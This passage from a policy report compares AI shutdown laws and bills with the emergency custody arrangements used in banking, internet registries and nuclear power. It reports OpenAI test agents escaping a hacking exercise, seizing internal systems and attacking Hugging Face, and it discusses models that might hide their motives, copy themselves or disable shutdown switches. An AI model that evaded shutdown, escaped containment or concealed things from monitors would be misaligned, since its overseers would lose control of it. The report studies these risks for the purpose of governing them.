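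Public evidence can also make a company look better prepared than it is. Stelling and colleagues note that companies may not do what their documents commit them to, and that their study scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. OpenAI had the best containment score of the five in August 2026, but in September its staff were unsure whether to stop a training run by hand after the automatic stop had failed.

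A score of zero matters to outsiders even if the company has a plan it hasn't published. A hospital that depends on a model cannot prepare for a shutdown procedure it knows nothing about. Outsiders also cannot hold a company to an unpublished commitment or notice when the company weakens it. The SaferAI reviewers found that some published commitments had become weaker between versions without a clear justification, which they could detect only because the earlier versions were public.

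### Secrecy and the outside reader

Developers have a sound reason for not publishing an emergency plan in full, since it would help intruders. A published shutdown procedure could also end up in the training data of the systems it is meant to stop, because developers train models on text from the internet.

This justifies keeping a plan's contents secret, but not its existence. Z.ai reported a rollback time, a recent drill and a designated commander without revealing the commander's name or the commands that start a rollback. It is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing that the last drill took place in March. Stelling and colleagues point out that one company's specific commitment weakens the claim that such commitments are impractical, and the same reasoning applies to Z.ai's answer.

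Summary facts of this kind are hard for the public to check. One remedy is to let a qualified outsider read the plan and report on it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for rigorous third-party assessment of leading developers' safety and security practices. They accept that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. On that view, publishing everything would be dangerous, and most readers would be unable to judge it.

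An outside reviewer could read the current emergency plan at the developer's office, without taking a copy. They would check that it names people who still work at the company, that its triggers are observable events, and that the earlier model it relies on is in the location given in the plan. They would then publish a short statement giving the plan's date and listing which items they found and which were missing. The developer can add a digital fingerprint of the document, which would not reveal the text but would let investigators confirm after an incident that nobody had rewritten the plan to match events.

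The METR and Redwood Research investigation at OpenAI is a precedent for this kind of access. It changed what the public knew about the Hugging Face attack but did not cover the company's response, which shows how much the usefulness of access depends on its terms. A reader of emergency plans would need to be free to examine the company's response and to say that something was missing. A developer that chooses and pays the reader can also replace one who finds too many faults.

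Even a good outside reader may mistake a fantasy document for a working plan, so they should also ask for records of the last time somebody carried out the plan. Because the reader leaves without a copy, a favourable report doesn't help a developer that has lost its network or gone bankrupt. To help in those cases, the reader would have to keep a copy of the plan, which brings back the risks of leaks and outdated copies.

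## What laws and bills require to be written, filed and tested

Outsiders need a developer's permission to inspect its emergency plan unless a law gives them the right to see it. The AI laws passed so far in the United States mostly require developers to publish documents about how they manage risk. Newer bills would also require them to keep the ability to shut a model down. Neither requirement gives anyone outside the developer a working copy of the shutdown instructions.

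### Filed frameworks and operational runbooks

A filed framework is a safety framework that a developer publishes or sends to an official. It might commit the developer to suspending any model that interferes with its own monitoring, and name the head of security as the person who decides. The runbook for the same event would give the address of the gateway in each region, the account that can close it, the command that stops failed copies from restarting, and the reading that confirms nothing is still running. An official who has only the framework could not help stop the model, but can judge afterwards whether the developer kept its commitment.

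Legal filing requirements suit frameworks better than runbooks. A framework states who decides what, so a yearly review is reasonable, but a runbook can be wrong the day after a release. A framework can still be readable with its trade secrets blacked out, whereas a runbook is useless without its addresses and account names. A law can still regulate runbooks without requiring developers to file them, by requiring each developer to have one and carry it out in front of an inspector.

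### California's vetoed bill of 2024

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, would have required a shutdown capability and a written protocol. It passed both houses in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. It would have applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million, and to some expensive modifications of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model itself and every modified copy under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to take into account the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

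The bill required the written protocol to describe in detail the conditions that would lead to a full shutdown, but it did not separately require the steps for carrying one out. A strict regulator might have obtained those steps through another clause, which required the protocol to describe how the developer would meet all its obligations, including the obligation to have a shutdown capability. But the protocol only had to be detailed enough for a third party to check that the company had followed it, and a third party would need far more detail to carry it out.

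The public and the state's Attorney General would each have received a redacted copy. The developer could have removed material to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The Attorney General could have seen the full text on request, and it would have been exempt from the state's public records law. The developer would have had to keep a full copy, with the date of every revision, for as long as the model was available and for five years afterward. Unless the Attorney General had already requested the full text, the developer would therefore have held the only complete copy. This would have been adequate for an investigation, but not for an emergency in which the developer had lost its network.

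Developers had 30 days after a material change to send the Attorney General a new redacted copy. If a developer made one such change a year, at a random time, and used the full 30 days, the Attorney General's copy would be out of date about 8% of the time. With four changes a year, the figure would be about 28%.

SB 1047 required tests of whether a model could cause serious harm and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit of compliance. It did not expressly require developers to rehearse a shutdown, though an auditor might have asked to watch one. The bill let the Attorney General sue a developer but gave no official the power to order a shutdown directly. According to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*, critics feared that the bill would stifle innovation and damage open-source AI, and Newsom called it "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public.

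### Laws already passed

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that large developers must publish a framework on how they manage safety incidents and assess catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than $1 billion in damage or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The law comes closest to requiring an emergency plan where it says the framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but a company can comply by describing a committee and a chain of escalation. SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut a model down or to rehearse their response.

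Developers report critical incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can seek penalties from companies that break the law, according to the Governor of California (2025). The office, which coordinates the state's disaster response, therefore learns about an AI incident but may not receive instructions for stopping it. It also may not learn about every serious incident. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the law sets a high bar for what companies must report, and that Newsom now wants the requirement to cover more cases in which developers lose control of a model.

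New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar laws, according to the same article. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like California's SB 53, relies on a published framework and incident reports. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

The EU AI Act goes further in one respect, because it lets an outside authority, the European Commission, require the provider of a powerful general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. This power covers products, so it suits a released model better than a prototype that escapes from a test. The Act also requires providers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A separate rule for high-risk uses, such as hiring, requires a "stop" button or similar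 procedure that halts the system in a safe state, but that rule does not apply yet.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories write a safety and security framework and give the AI Office access to an unredacted version within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office thus receives a fuller document than California's Attorney General would have under SB 1047, and receives it sooner. The framework doesn't include the commands for stopping a model, so officials who needed them would have to ask the company.

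In September 2025, China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued an emergency response guide for companies that provide generative AI services. The guide covers how to classify a security incident and what to do at each stage of the response, which makes it closer to a runbook than the American frameworks are. Companies are not legally required to follow it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

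The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would create a national duty to be able to stop a model. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so the introduced bill may differ in some details.

The draft applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing, and that offer those systems to others. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. SB 1047 expressly included training in its definition of a shutdown, but the new draft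 does not, so it is unclear whether a developer would have to be able to halt a training run like the one that OpenAI stopped by hand in September.

The draft requires companies to have the ability but not a written plan. A company could comply by having one engineer who knows the commands, even if that engineer has never written them down. It would have no express duty to deposit instructions with anyone or to rehearse them. The Secretary could subpoena documents and might obtain a plan if the company had one, but probably not in time to help during an emergency.

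The draft lists rollback among the measures that the Secretary must consider when writing the rules. The list begins with slowing the model down and disabling particular features, and ends with moving whatever depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether any of these steps could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the Secretary can consider a measure and then leave it out, so the draft does not guarantee that any developer will keep a known-good version ready. The department would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a model down, twice as long as it has to issue the binding rules, so the rules could come out before the standards.

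If a technical defect puts a company in breach, the law gives the company 30 days after discovering the defect to correct it, and then treats the breach as if it had not happened. This is fair to a developer that tests its shutdown system, finds a fault and repairs it. But it also benefits a developer that never tests, because the 30 days do not begin until somebody discovers the fault, which might first happen during an emergency. A duty to test every quarter would remove this advantage without punishing honest mistakes.

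#### Orders and evidence

The Secretary could order a developer to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Such incidents include a model interfering with a shutdown, hiding something from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

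A developer that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of what the system did), notify users, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance by audit, inspection or other means. These steps are useful, and an operator could copy them into a runbook. But the duty to preserve evidence begins only with the order. A company has up to 15 days to report an incident, and the Secretary needs time to decide, so a system that routinely deletes its logs after two weeks could destroy them before the duty applied. Starting the duty when the company discovers the incident would cover that period.

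Under the draft, a developer that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. The maximum fine would ruin a company that earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. A company that earns $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, might survive it for some time. The department could also ask the Attorney General to go to court, but it would still depend on the developer's own engineers to carry out the shutdown.

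#### The exclusion of structured testing

An event counts as a covered incident only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exemption makes sense because researchers deliberately put models in situations where they might resist a shutdown, and a law that treated each successful resistance as a national incident would discourage the research. But The Next Web points out that OpenAI's agents were taking part in a hacking test when they attacked Hugging Face.

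The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to that attack, but the draft may not cover it. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion for testing ended when the agents got out. It does not define "other structured testing", so the company could reply that the agents were still running a structured test. One more sentence in the bill could settle the question before an emergency, by ending the exclusion as soon as a system reaches anything outside the test environment without permission.

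Lieu's office also says that the Department of Commerce had to use export law "awkwardly" to shut down Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, and that the bill addresses this problem. The bill would give the government a more direct power, with a procedure for appeal. But the concern with Fable was apparently that people could jailbreak it, and the incidents the draft covers mostly involve a model acting against the wishes of its developer or operator. The government might therefore have found it hard to use the new power against Fable and gone back to export controls.

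According to his office, Rep. Ted Lieu said the bill as written would not affect models with published weights, which he called a difficult problem.

### A switch that stays with the company

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler measure, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way to shut it off. The company would decide when to use it, Anews reports, and the government would have no switch of its own.

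This avoids the risk that officials might misuse a shutdown power, but it does not address managers who are unwilling to shut down a model. The measure would help when a company wants to stop its model and nobody has built the means to do so, which is a realistic fault in new software. But in June 2026 OpenAI could already stop its tests, and its staff decided to let them continue.

On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it. Kennedy told Fox News that his party had no appetite for acting on AI (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026). The day before Kennedy's request, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators of both parties expected none of the AI bills then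 before Congress to advance.

### California's recommendations of November 2026

Two days after Paul's objection, Newsom ordered a new review of California's AI laws. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, the order brought back the shutdown requirement from the bill he had vetoed, but only for study. A panel of four experts advised on the recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November.

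The California proposals would require developers to write "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down in an emergency. Together, the written protocol, outside check and demonstration come closer to a tested emergency plan than anything in SB 53 or the federal draft.

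The value of a required demonstration depends largely on what counts as one. An engineer who closes a gateway while every system is working shows that the command exists, but not that anyone could close it after losing the login system, or that a deputy could do so from the written instructions. Legislators could leave such details to the state's technical standards, which the panel also wants, but someone has to write them down.

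California would license the outside verifiers and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise. The state might also choose which verifier examines which company. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. Having the state assign verifiers would relieve that pressure better than licensing alone. Neither published account specifies whether the verifier or the state would keep a copy of the protocol.

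The state could order an immediate shutdown, a power Jefferson Public Radio describes as meant for cases where a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Those cases most clearly need an outside authority. A state official would still need to know what to order. If the verifier had already checked the protocol, the official could tell the company to carry out a named procedure within the time the company had given for it.

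The panel would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The change could have mattered at OpenAI, where staff found on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal service. If the law had required OpenAI to report this, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A 48-hour deadline would have fallen on 7 July, four days before the attack began. The report would have helped only if an official had read it quickly and asked whether it was safe to restart the tests.

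None of this is law. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with them on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

### Six questions about each measure

In the table, "not described" means that press accounts of the measure leave the point open.

| Measure and status | Must be able to shut down? | Must write a plan? | Outsider gets a copy? | Must test the plan? | Must preserve weights and logs? | Must obey an outside order? |
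|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | Yes | Yes, a protocol with shutdown conditions | Redacted copy to the public and Attorney General; full text on request | No rehearsal; yearly audit of compliance | Protocol and its revisions; no express duty for weights | No direct order; Attorney General could sue |
| California SB 53 (law) | No | Framework only | Published, with redactions | No | No express duty | No shutdown order |
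| New York RAISE Act (enacted, effective January 2027) | No | Framework only | Published, with redactions | No | No express duty | No shutdown order |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Not described | Framework, as in SB 53 | Published, as in SB 53 | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| EU AI Act (law, partly in application) | "Stop" function for high-risk uses, not yet applicable | No express duty to write a shutdown plan | No duty to file one | No rehearsal | No express duty for weights | Yes, on restriction, withdrawal or recall |
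| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | No express duty | Framework | Unredacted framework to the AI Office | No express rehearsal | Incident records; no express duty for weights | No power beyond the Act's |
| China's emergency-response guide (voluntary) | No duty | Advice only | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed; draft of 13 July 2026) | Yes | No | No, though officials could subpoena documents | No | Yes, after an order | Yes |
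| AI Emergency Button Act (proposed; blocked in the Senate) | Yes | Not described | Not described | Not described | Not described | No, the company decides |
| California recommendations (proposed, November 2026) | Yes | Yes, a containment protocol | An outsider verifies it; custody not described | Demonstration of shutdown ability | Not described | Yes |

### Objections and replies

Rand Paul objected mainly to the breadth of Kennedy's bill. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, Anews reports, and warned that search engines could also be affected. He thought it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI. Kennedy answered that another study would only cause delay, and said he wanted to balance innovation and safety.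 The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that Kennedy called his bill imperfect but necessary.

Kennedy's reply addresses timing better than breadth, which depends on how a law defines an advanced model. The House draft is narrower than Paul feared. A small company that makes prescription software would fall below the draft's revenue threshold, although a very large one whose product contains a powerful model might not. The small company could still lose its service if the developer of the underlying model had to shut that model down. Doctors who use the software would then need a fallback, whether or not the law required the software company to build a shutdown switch.

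TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern for businesses generally. The House draft addresses it by directing the Secretary to consider backups and earlier versions, and by requiring developers to notify users of an order "to the extent practicable". A firm duty to keep a tested fallback for safety-critical customers would address it better, though it would cost developers more.

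Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that a mandated switch would help much in a real intrusion. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he argued that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately, and far more likely to use it wrongly or create new problems. He also described the Hugging Face attack as a system doing what people had directed it to do, but this point is weak because OpenAI had not told its agents to attack another company. His doubt about speed is stronger, because the Secretary has to consult two other officials before giving an order, while OpenAI's agents needed only hours to gain control of a research cluster. The duty to build a switch could still help in a fast emergency, because the company can use it without waiting for the government.

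Semafor warns that a capable model may know that people could switch it off, and could copy itself elsewhere, hide its motives or disable the switch. The House draft treats interference and concealment as grounds for an order, but an order does not ensure that the switch works. For that, developers would have to keep the controls out of the model's reach and test them against a model that is trying to resist. A requirement to maintain a "technical capability" does not specify how hard the test should be.

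Thierer also warns that companies may do only what the government requires, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network and a supporter of the bill, argued in the statement from Lieu's office that brakes allow cars to go fast, and that developers with reliable controls will release products sooner and sell them in higher-stakes markets. Doing so is a benefit if the controls work, but with untested controls it is the overcompensation that Sagan warned about. The House draft would let a developer release products sooner and in these markets without ever having rehearsed a shutdown.

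Any government order raises the fear of misuse. Under the House draft, the action must be proportionate to the incident, and the Secretary must report it to Congress. A company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the Secretary then has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. The order stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders, which is sensible if the danger is real, but a mistaken order could interrupt a service for a week before the company received any decision. Anthropic's customers lost Fable for 19 days under export controls, so a week would still be an improvement if officials used the new procedure instead of export controls.

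## Outside custody in finance, internet registries and nuclear power

An official who can order an AI shutdown still needs someone who knows how to carry it out. Regulators of banks, internet registries and nuclear plants have faced the same problem for years. They require companies to share emergency plans with outsiders, or prepare an outsider to take over, and some of these arrangements have been tested in real emergencies.

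### Banks' living wills

A resolution plan, or "living will", describes how to sell, break up or close a failing bank without spreading panic to others. Large American banks write two kinds. One covers the whole banking group and assumes the parent company goes through ordinary bankruptcy. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, requires this plan from every group with at least $250 billion in assets and from some smaller ones, as the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2024) explain in a letter to Citigroup.

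The other plan covers only the insured bank inside the group and goes to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). When a bank fails, the FDIC normally takes over as receiver, with legal power to run, sell or close the bank. The FDIC therefore has the authority to carry out the plan it holds. No AI law or bill described so far gives the holder of a plan that much power.

Regulators also test the group plans. They reviewed those that the eight largest banks filed in July 2023 and found weaknesses at Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, according to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2024). All four weaknesses concerned derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. A failing bank has to close out thousands of them in an orderly way.

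The regulators gave Citigroup a failure scenario that differed from the one in its plan, and asked it to simulate closing out its derivatives twice, first quickly and then with time for its usual checks. Citigroup's forecasting tools could not take in the new assumptions. Unreliable data also led to materially wrong estimates of the capital and cash it would need. Bloomberg (2024) reported a similar fault in JPMorgan's plan, which couldn't update some economic conditions. Someone who only read Citigroup's plan would probably have missed the problem, because the bank had chosen the scenario behind its figures.

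Citigroup did better at managing collateral, the assets that a borrower pledges against a debt. It used its everyday processes, which still worked when the regulators changed the conditions. This supports the earlier advice to use the emergency runbook for ordinary rollbacks. An outside tester could likewise change the conditions for an AI developer by introducing a fault that its runbook does not describe.

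The FDIC judged that the weakness in Citigroup's plan made it not credible, while the Federal Reserve found a lesser "shortcoming". Under their joint rule the milder finding prevails, which protects a bank from one overly strict reviewer but can leave a doubtful plan in place for longer. If two bodies are to check an AI developer's plan, the rules should settle in advance whose judgement counts when they disagree.

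In May 2026 the Federal Reserve and FDIC announced that all four banks had fixed their weaknesses and that the 2025 plans had no new ones (*Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters*, 2026). Citigroup had built a new forecasting system, according to Banking Dive. The banks had submitted the faulty plans nearly three years earlier, which is longer than many AI models stay in service.

GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies*, a review by Congress's audit office, found that regulators had identified most weaknesses in the plans from 2013 to 2015 and fewer since. The plans may well have improved, but banks may also have learned what reviewers look for, as Clarke would expect with symbolic plans. The Citigroup test is better evidence than the falling count because the bank couldn't pass it by writing well.

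### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, the day after depositors withdrew $42 billion. It had a resolution plan on file, and in the public part the bank wrote that the plan would allow an "efficient and orderly resolution" (Silicon Valley Bank, 2022). The plan's information generally dated from the end of 2021, so it was more than 14 months old when the bank failed.

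The FDIC had not finished its first review of the plans that banks filed in December 2022, according to *Bank resolution planning should promote preparedness not paperwork*, an opinion piece in American Banker. The piece suggests that the FDIC had collected too much information. The agency also lacked some of what it needed to act on a plan. *FDIC not ready to handle regional bank failures* (2024), in ABA Banking Journal, reports that the agency's inspector general concluded that it had not fully met its needs for staff and technology, and that its planning, training and exercises fell short of best practice. In a later summary, FDIC OIG (2025) added that the agency's divisions had not worked together to ensure every system was adequate for a large failure.

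The FDIC still managed the failure. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank Failures* describes how the agency moved all of the bank's deposits into a bridge bank, a temporary bank under its own control. The FDIC later sold the business. It did the same with Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. Both cases required an exception to the FDIC's usual duty to choose the cheapest solution. The agency's legal power and access to money seem to have mattered much more than the filed document.

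In the speech *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*, Hill (2025), then the FDIC's acting chairman, said the agency took over $273 billion in Federal Reserve loans from the banks that failed in 2023. The FDIC needed nearly nine months to repay them. Hill also said that both bridge banks lost deposits and value after the failures, and compared them to a melting ice cube. He therefore prefers to sell a failed bank over a weekend. An AI service that loses its engineers and customers during a wind-down could lose value in the same way.

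The FDIC's rule makes banks file a list of key employees, because the agency has to know whom to talk to when a bank fails. Hill considers the filed list less useful than the bank's ability to produce an accurate one when it fails. The same would be true of an AI developer's list of every machine that runs the current model. But the live list may be unavailable in an emergency, so a dated copy kept outside the company is still worth having.

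When Credit Suisse failed in March 2023, Swiss authorities had prepared a "bail-in", which turns some of a bank's debt into shares so that its lenders bear the losses. They instead arranged a takeover by UBS, a rival bank. Hill cites a later international review in which staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission said that a bail-in would have faced legal challenges under American securities law. The bail-in was never tested, and it is unclear how much the legal problem influenced the Swiss decision, so the case is weak evidence that the plan would have failed.

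Citigroup's case shows that a plan can still face a foreign legal obstacle after regulators have worked on it for years. In the 2024 letter, regulators told Citigroup to list every approval it would need from a foreign authority, how to get it, when to start and what might prevent it. AI developers have reason to make a similar list. The June 2026 order that barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos would probably also have stopped a foreign custodian from running either model.

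### Less paper and fewer compulsory tests

American regulators have since reduced what banks must file. In April 2025 the FDIC waived several parts of its rule, including a standard for judging whether a plan was credible. In June 2026 its board voted unanimously to propose permanent changes that would remove more than half of the required content, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). Under the proposal, as described in the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026), only insured banks with more than $100 billion in assets would file, instead of those with $50 billion or more. All of them would file every three years. They would no longer send shorter updates in between, but would still have to report major changes such as a merger.

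The proposal would also end compulsory testing of what banks can do, although Hill had said in a speech eight months earlier that he wanted to move away from "static plans" and towards testing. A voluntary test would replace it, giving a bank 48 hours to fill a virtual data room, an online store of documents for possible buyers. A bank that passed would pay less for deposit insurance, saving 0.5 basis points (0.005%) of the amount on which the FDIC charges it. If that amount were $200 billion, the bank would save $10 million a year.

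A discount is an attractive idea for AI because it would give developers a reason to volunteer for a test and to pass it. The test is easier than a real failure, though, because banks would get at least four weeks' notice and could use that time to put their documents in order. Silicon Valley Bank closed within a day of the run on its deposits. A bank with an incomplete data room would get no discount.

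Banks could earn a second discount of the same size by giving the FDIC temporary access to their data, so that it can build systems to receive the data quickly if a bank fails. This would prepare the FDIC for its own task, which a filed plan does not do. Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the proposal does not discuss the cybersecurity or privacy risks. An AI developer that let a regulator connect to its systems would face the same risks, to its model weights as well as its customers' records.

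Jonathan Gould, a senior bank regulator who sits on the FDIC's board, has a more basic objection. According to the memo, he pointed to parts of the rule that could be seen as making banks do the FDIC's own preparation. His objection is reasonable where the FDIC will be in charge. But an AI developer knows its own model far better than any official does, so a regulator that wrote its own shutdown plan would still need the developer's instructions.

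### The UK's 48-hour rule

British rules require an investment firm that holds clients' money or assets to keep a "resolution pack", a set of records that lets somebody return the property if the firm fails. The firm usually keeps the pack itself rather than placing it in outside custody, but the rules limit how long it can take an outsider to get it.

The FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, requires the firm to ensure that an administrator, the specialist who takes charge of an insolvent company, can retrieve every document within 48 hours of being appointed. The same limit applies if the regulator or the Bank of England asks for a document while the firm is still healthy, so they can easily test the arrangement. An earlier version of the rule, reproduced in the PRA Rulebook, required some records to be available immediately. The rule has covered payment and electronic-money firms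 since 7 May 2026, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting's *The CASS 10A Resolution Pack*.

The FCA's *CASS resolution pack* (2024) requires the pack to start with a master document that contains enough information to find all the others. Another document lists the banks and other institutions that hold the clients' property. A master document would suit an AI emergency plan well, because the runbooks, credentials and old model versions are likely to be in different places. Maersk lost the index to its backups in 2017 and had to work out which ones had survived.

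Two days is reasonable for an administrator who has to return money, but far too long when AI agents are attacking another company. A rule for AI could use the same method with a shorter deadline. An official might telephone on a normal working day and ask the developer to produce its shutdown procedure within 30 minutes, without using the main login system. The official would not need to keep a copy, and the developer would discover any obstacles, such as the only printed copy being in a locked office.

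This works only while somebody responds. An administrator of an insolvent firm legally controls its offices and staff, but an outsider may control neither when an AI company refuses to act.

### A registry with a standby operator

Internet registries come closest to letting an outsider carry out the plan. A registry keeps the master list of web addresses under one ending, such as .wed. If it fails, those addresses can stop working even though the websites themselves are fine. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, prepares for this with a deposit of data and a standby company.

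Under its contract with ICANN, a registry deposits its data with an approved escrow agent every day. It normally sends a complete copy once a week and only the changes on the other days. The agent checks that each deposit arrived in the right format and reports the result to ICANN. Because every registry uses a standard format, another operator can load the data without help from the company that created it.

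The standby company is called an emergency back-end registry operator. ICANN (2017) may activate one temporarily if any of five functions has been down for too long:

- answering computers that ask where an address leads;
- registering new addresses and changing old ones;
- letting people look up registration data;
- depositing data with the escrow agent;
- maintaining the digital signatures that protect answers from forgery.

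The limit on downtime is four hours a week for answering queries from computers, and 24 hours for registering and looking up addresses. Failing to make deposits also counts as an emergency, even if the service is running normally. This rule is useful to copy because an outside copy of an AI plan could otherwise go out of date for months without anyone acting.

#### The .wed case

The .wed address ending, meant for weddings, belonged to Atgron, a small American company, and CoCCA of New Zealand ran the technical systems. *As .wed goes EBERO, did the first new gTLD just fail?* (Murphy, 2017) reports that their agreement expired at the end of November 2017. According to cctld.ru, the registry could not reach a new agreement. InternetNews.me reported that ICANN's official reason for stepping in was a failure of the service for looking up registration data.

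ICANN activated Nominet, the company that runs .uk, as the standby operator for .wed on 7 December 2017, according to a later ICANN contract (2019). The two had signed a standby contract almost four years earlier. The transfer followed on 8 December, according to IANA's *Delegation Record for .WED*. IANA, a part of ICANN's organisation, maintains the root zone, the internet's central directory of address endings. Once the root zone listed Nominet's computers for .wed, queries about .wed addresses went to Nominet.

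Atgron therefore did not have to switch anything off or hand over a password. Nominet, the standby operator, had the data and working machines, and ICANN could redirect the traffic. All three were necessary, because with the escrowed data alone Nominet would have had an accurate list of addresses but no way to make them reachable.

The case was easy because the registry was small and the end of the contract was known in advance. Murphy also understood the handover to be "controlled", so CoCCA may well have supplied the data directly, which would have tested the escrow copy less than a sudden disappearance. When ICANN later reappointed Nominet, Nominet described itself as the only emergency operator that had been called on. Domain Incite's *ICANN tests emergency registry with dead dot-brand* reports that ICANN also tried the system on an abandoned brand name. These results are encouraging,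 but they are little evidence of how the system would handle the sudden loss of a domain ending with millions of addresses.

The emergency did not end on schedule either. Domain Incite describes a programme that keeps failed domain endings running for up to three years, but IANA's record for .wed, last updated in January 2025, still listed the emergency service more than seven years after the transfer. Keeping a small registry running costs little. An AI model needs expensive machines for as long as anyone uses it, so a substitute operator would want a closing date and a source of money before agreeing to take over. ICANN addressed the funding by requiring the new registries of that period to provide a financial guarantee for the five functions.

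### Software escrow

Source code escrow, used for business software, is a less demanding version of the registry's deposit. Source code is the text that programmers write. Unlike registry data, it differs with each deposit, and the deposit's value depends on whether someone unfamiliar with the code can turn it into a working program.

An escrow agent may check only that the deposited files open and match a list. For a higher fee, it may build the program on a clean computer, using only what the supplier deposited, and then run it. The simpler check would not reveal that a build tool is missing or that the program needs a password only the supplier's engineers know.

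The difference matters most after a supplier goes bankrupt, because a customer who only then finds that nobody can build the program may have no one to ask for the missing part.

The AI equivalent of a clean build is to load the deposited known-good version on machines outside the developer's network and compare its answers with a stored set. The tester would need the weights and everything else that a rollback has to restore. The model might start even if a classifier is missing, so the test questions should include some that the classifier is supposed to block. Such a test could occupy expensive hardware for several hours, but that is much better than discovering during a wind-down that the deposit doesn't work.

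### Nuclear plants and the public outside them

Nuclear plant operators and public authorities have separate emergency plans. In the United States, the operator's plan covers the reactor and the workers, while state and local governments plan for warning, sheltering and evacuating residents. The NRC reviews the operator's plan and receives a report within 30 days of each change. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) reviews the state and local plans.

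The two sets of plans use the same scale of four emergency levels. When conditions at the plant reach one of them, the operator declares an emergency and has 15 minutes to notify the state and local authorities. Their task is to move people, so they need to know how bad the situation is and which way the wind is blowing, but not how to cool a reactor.

Each plant usually holds a full exercise with the authorities every two years. The NRC evaluates the operator, and FEMA evaluates the governments. If the NRC finds that preparations no longer give reasonable assurance of protecting the public, and the problem remains after four months, it has to decide whether to shut the reactor down. The operator therefore has a strong interest in the quality of the governments' plans. An AI developer would have a similar interest in its customers' fallbacks if a regulator could suspend a model because a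 hospital using it had no fallback.

#### The off-site centre at Fukushima

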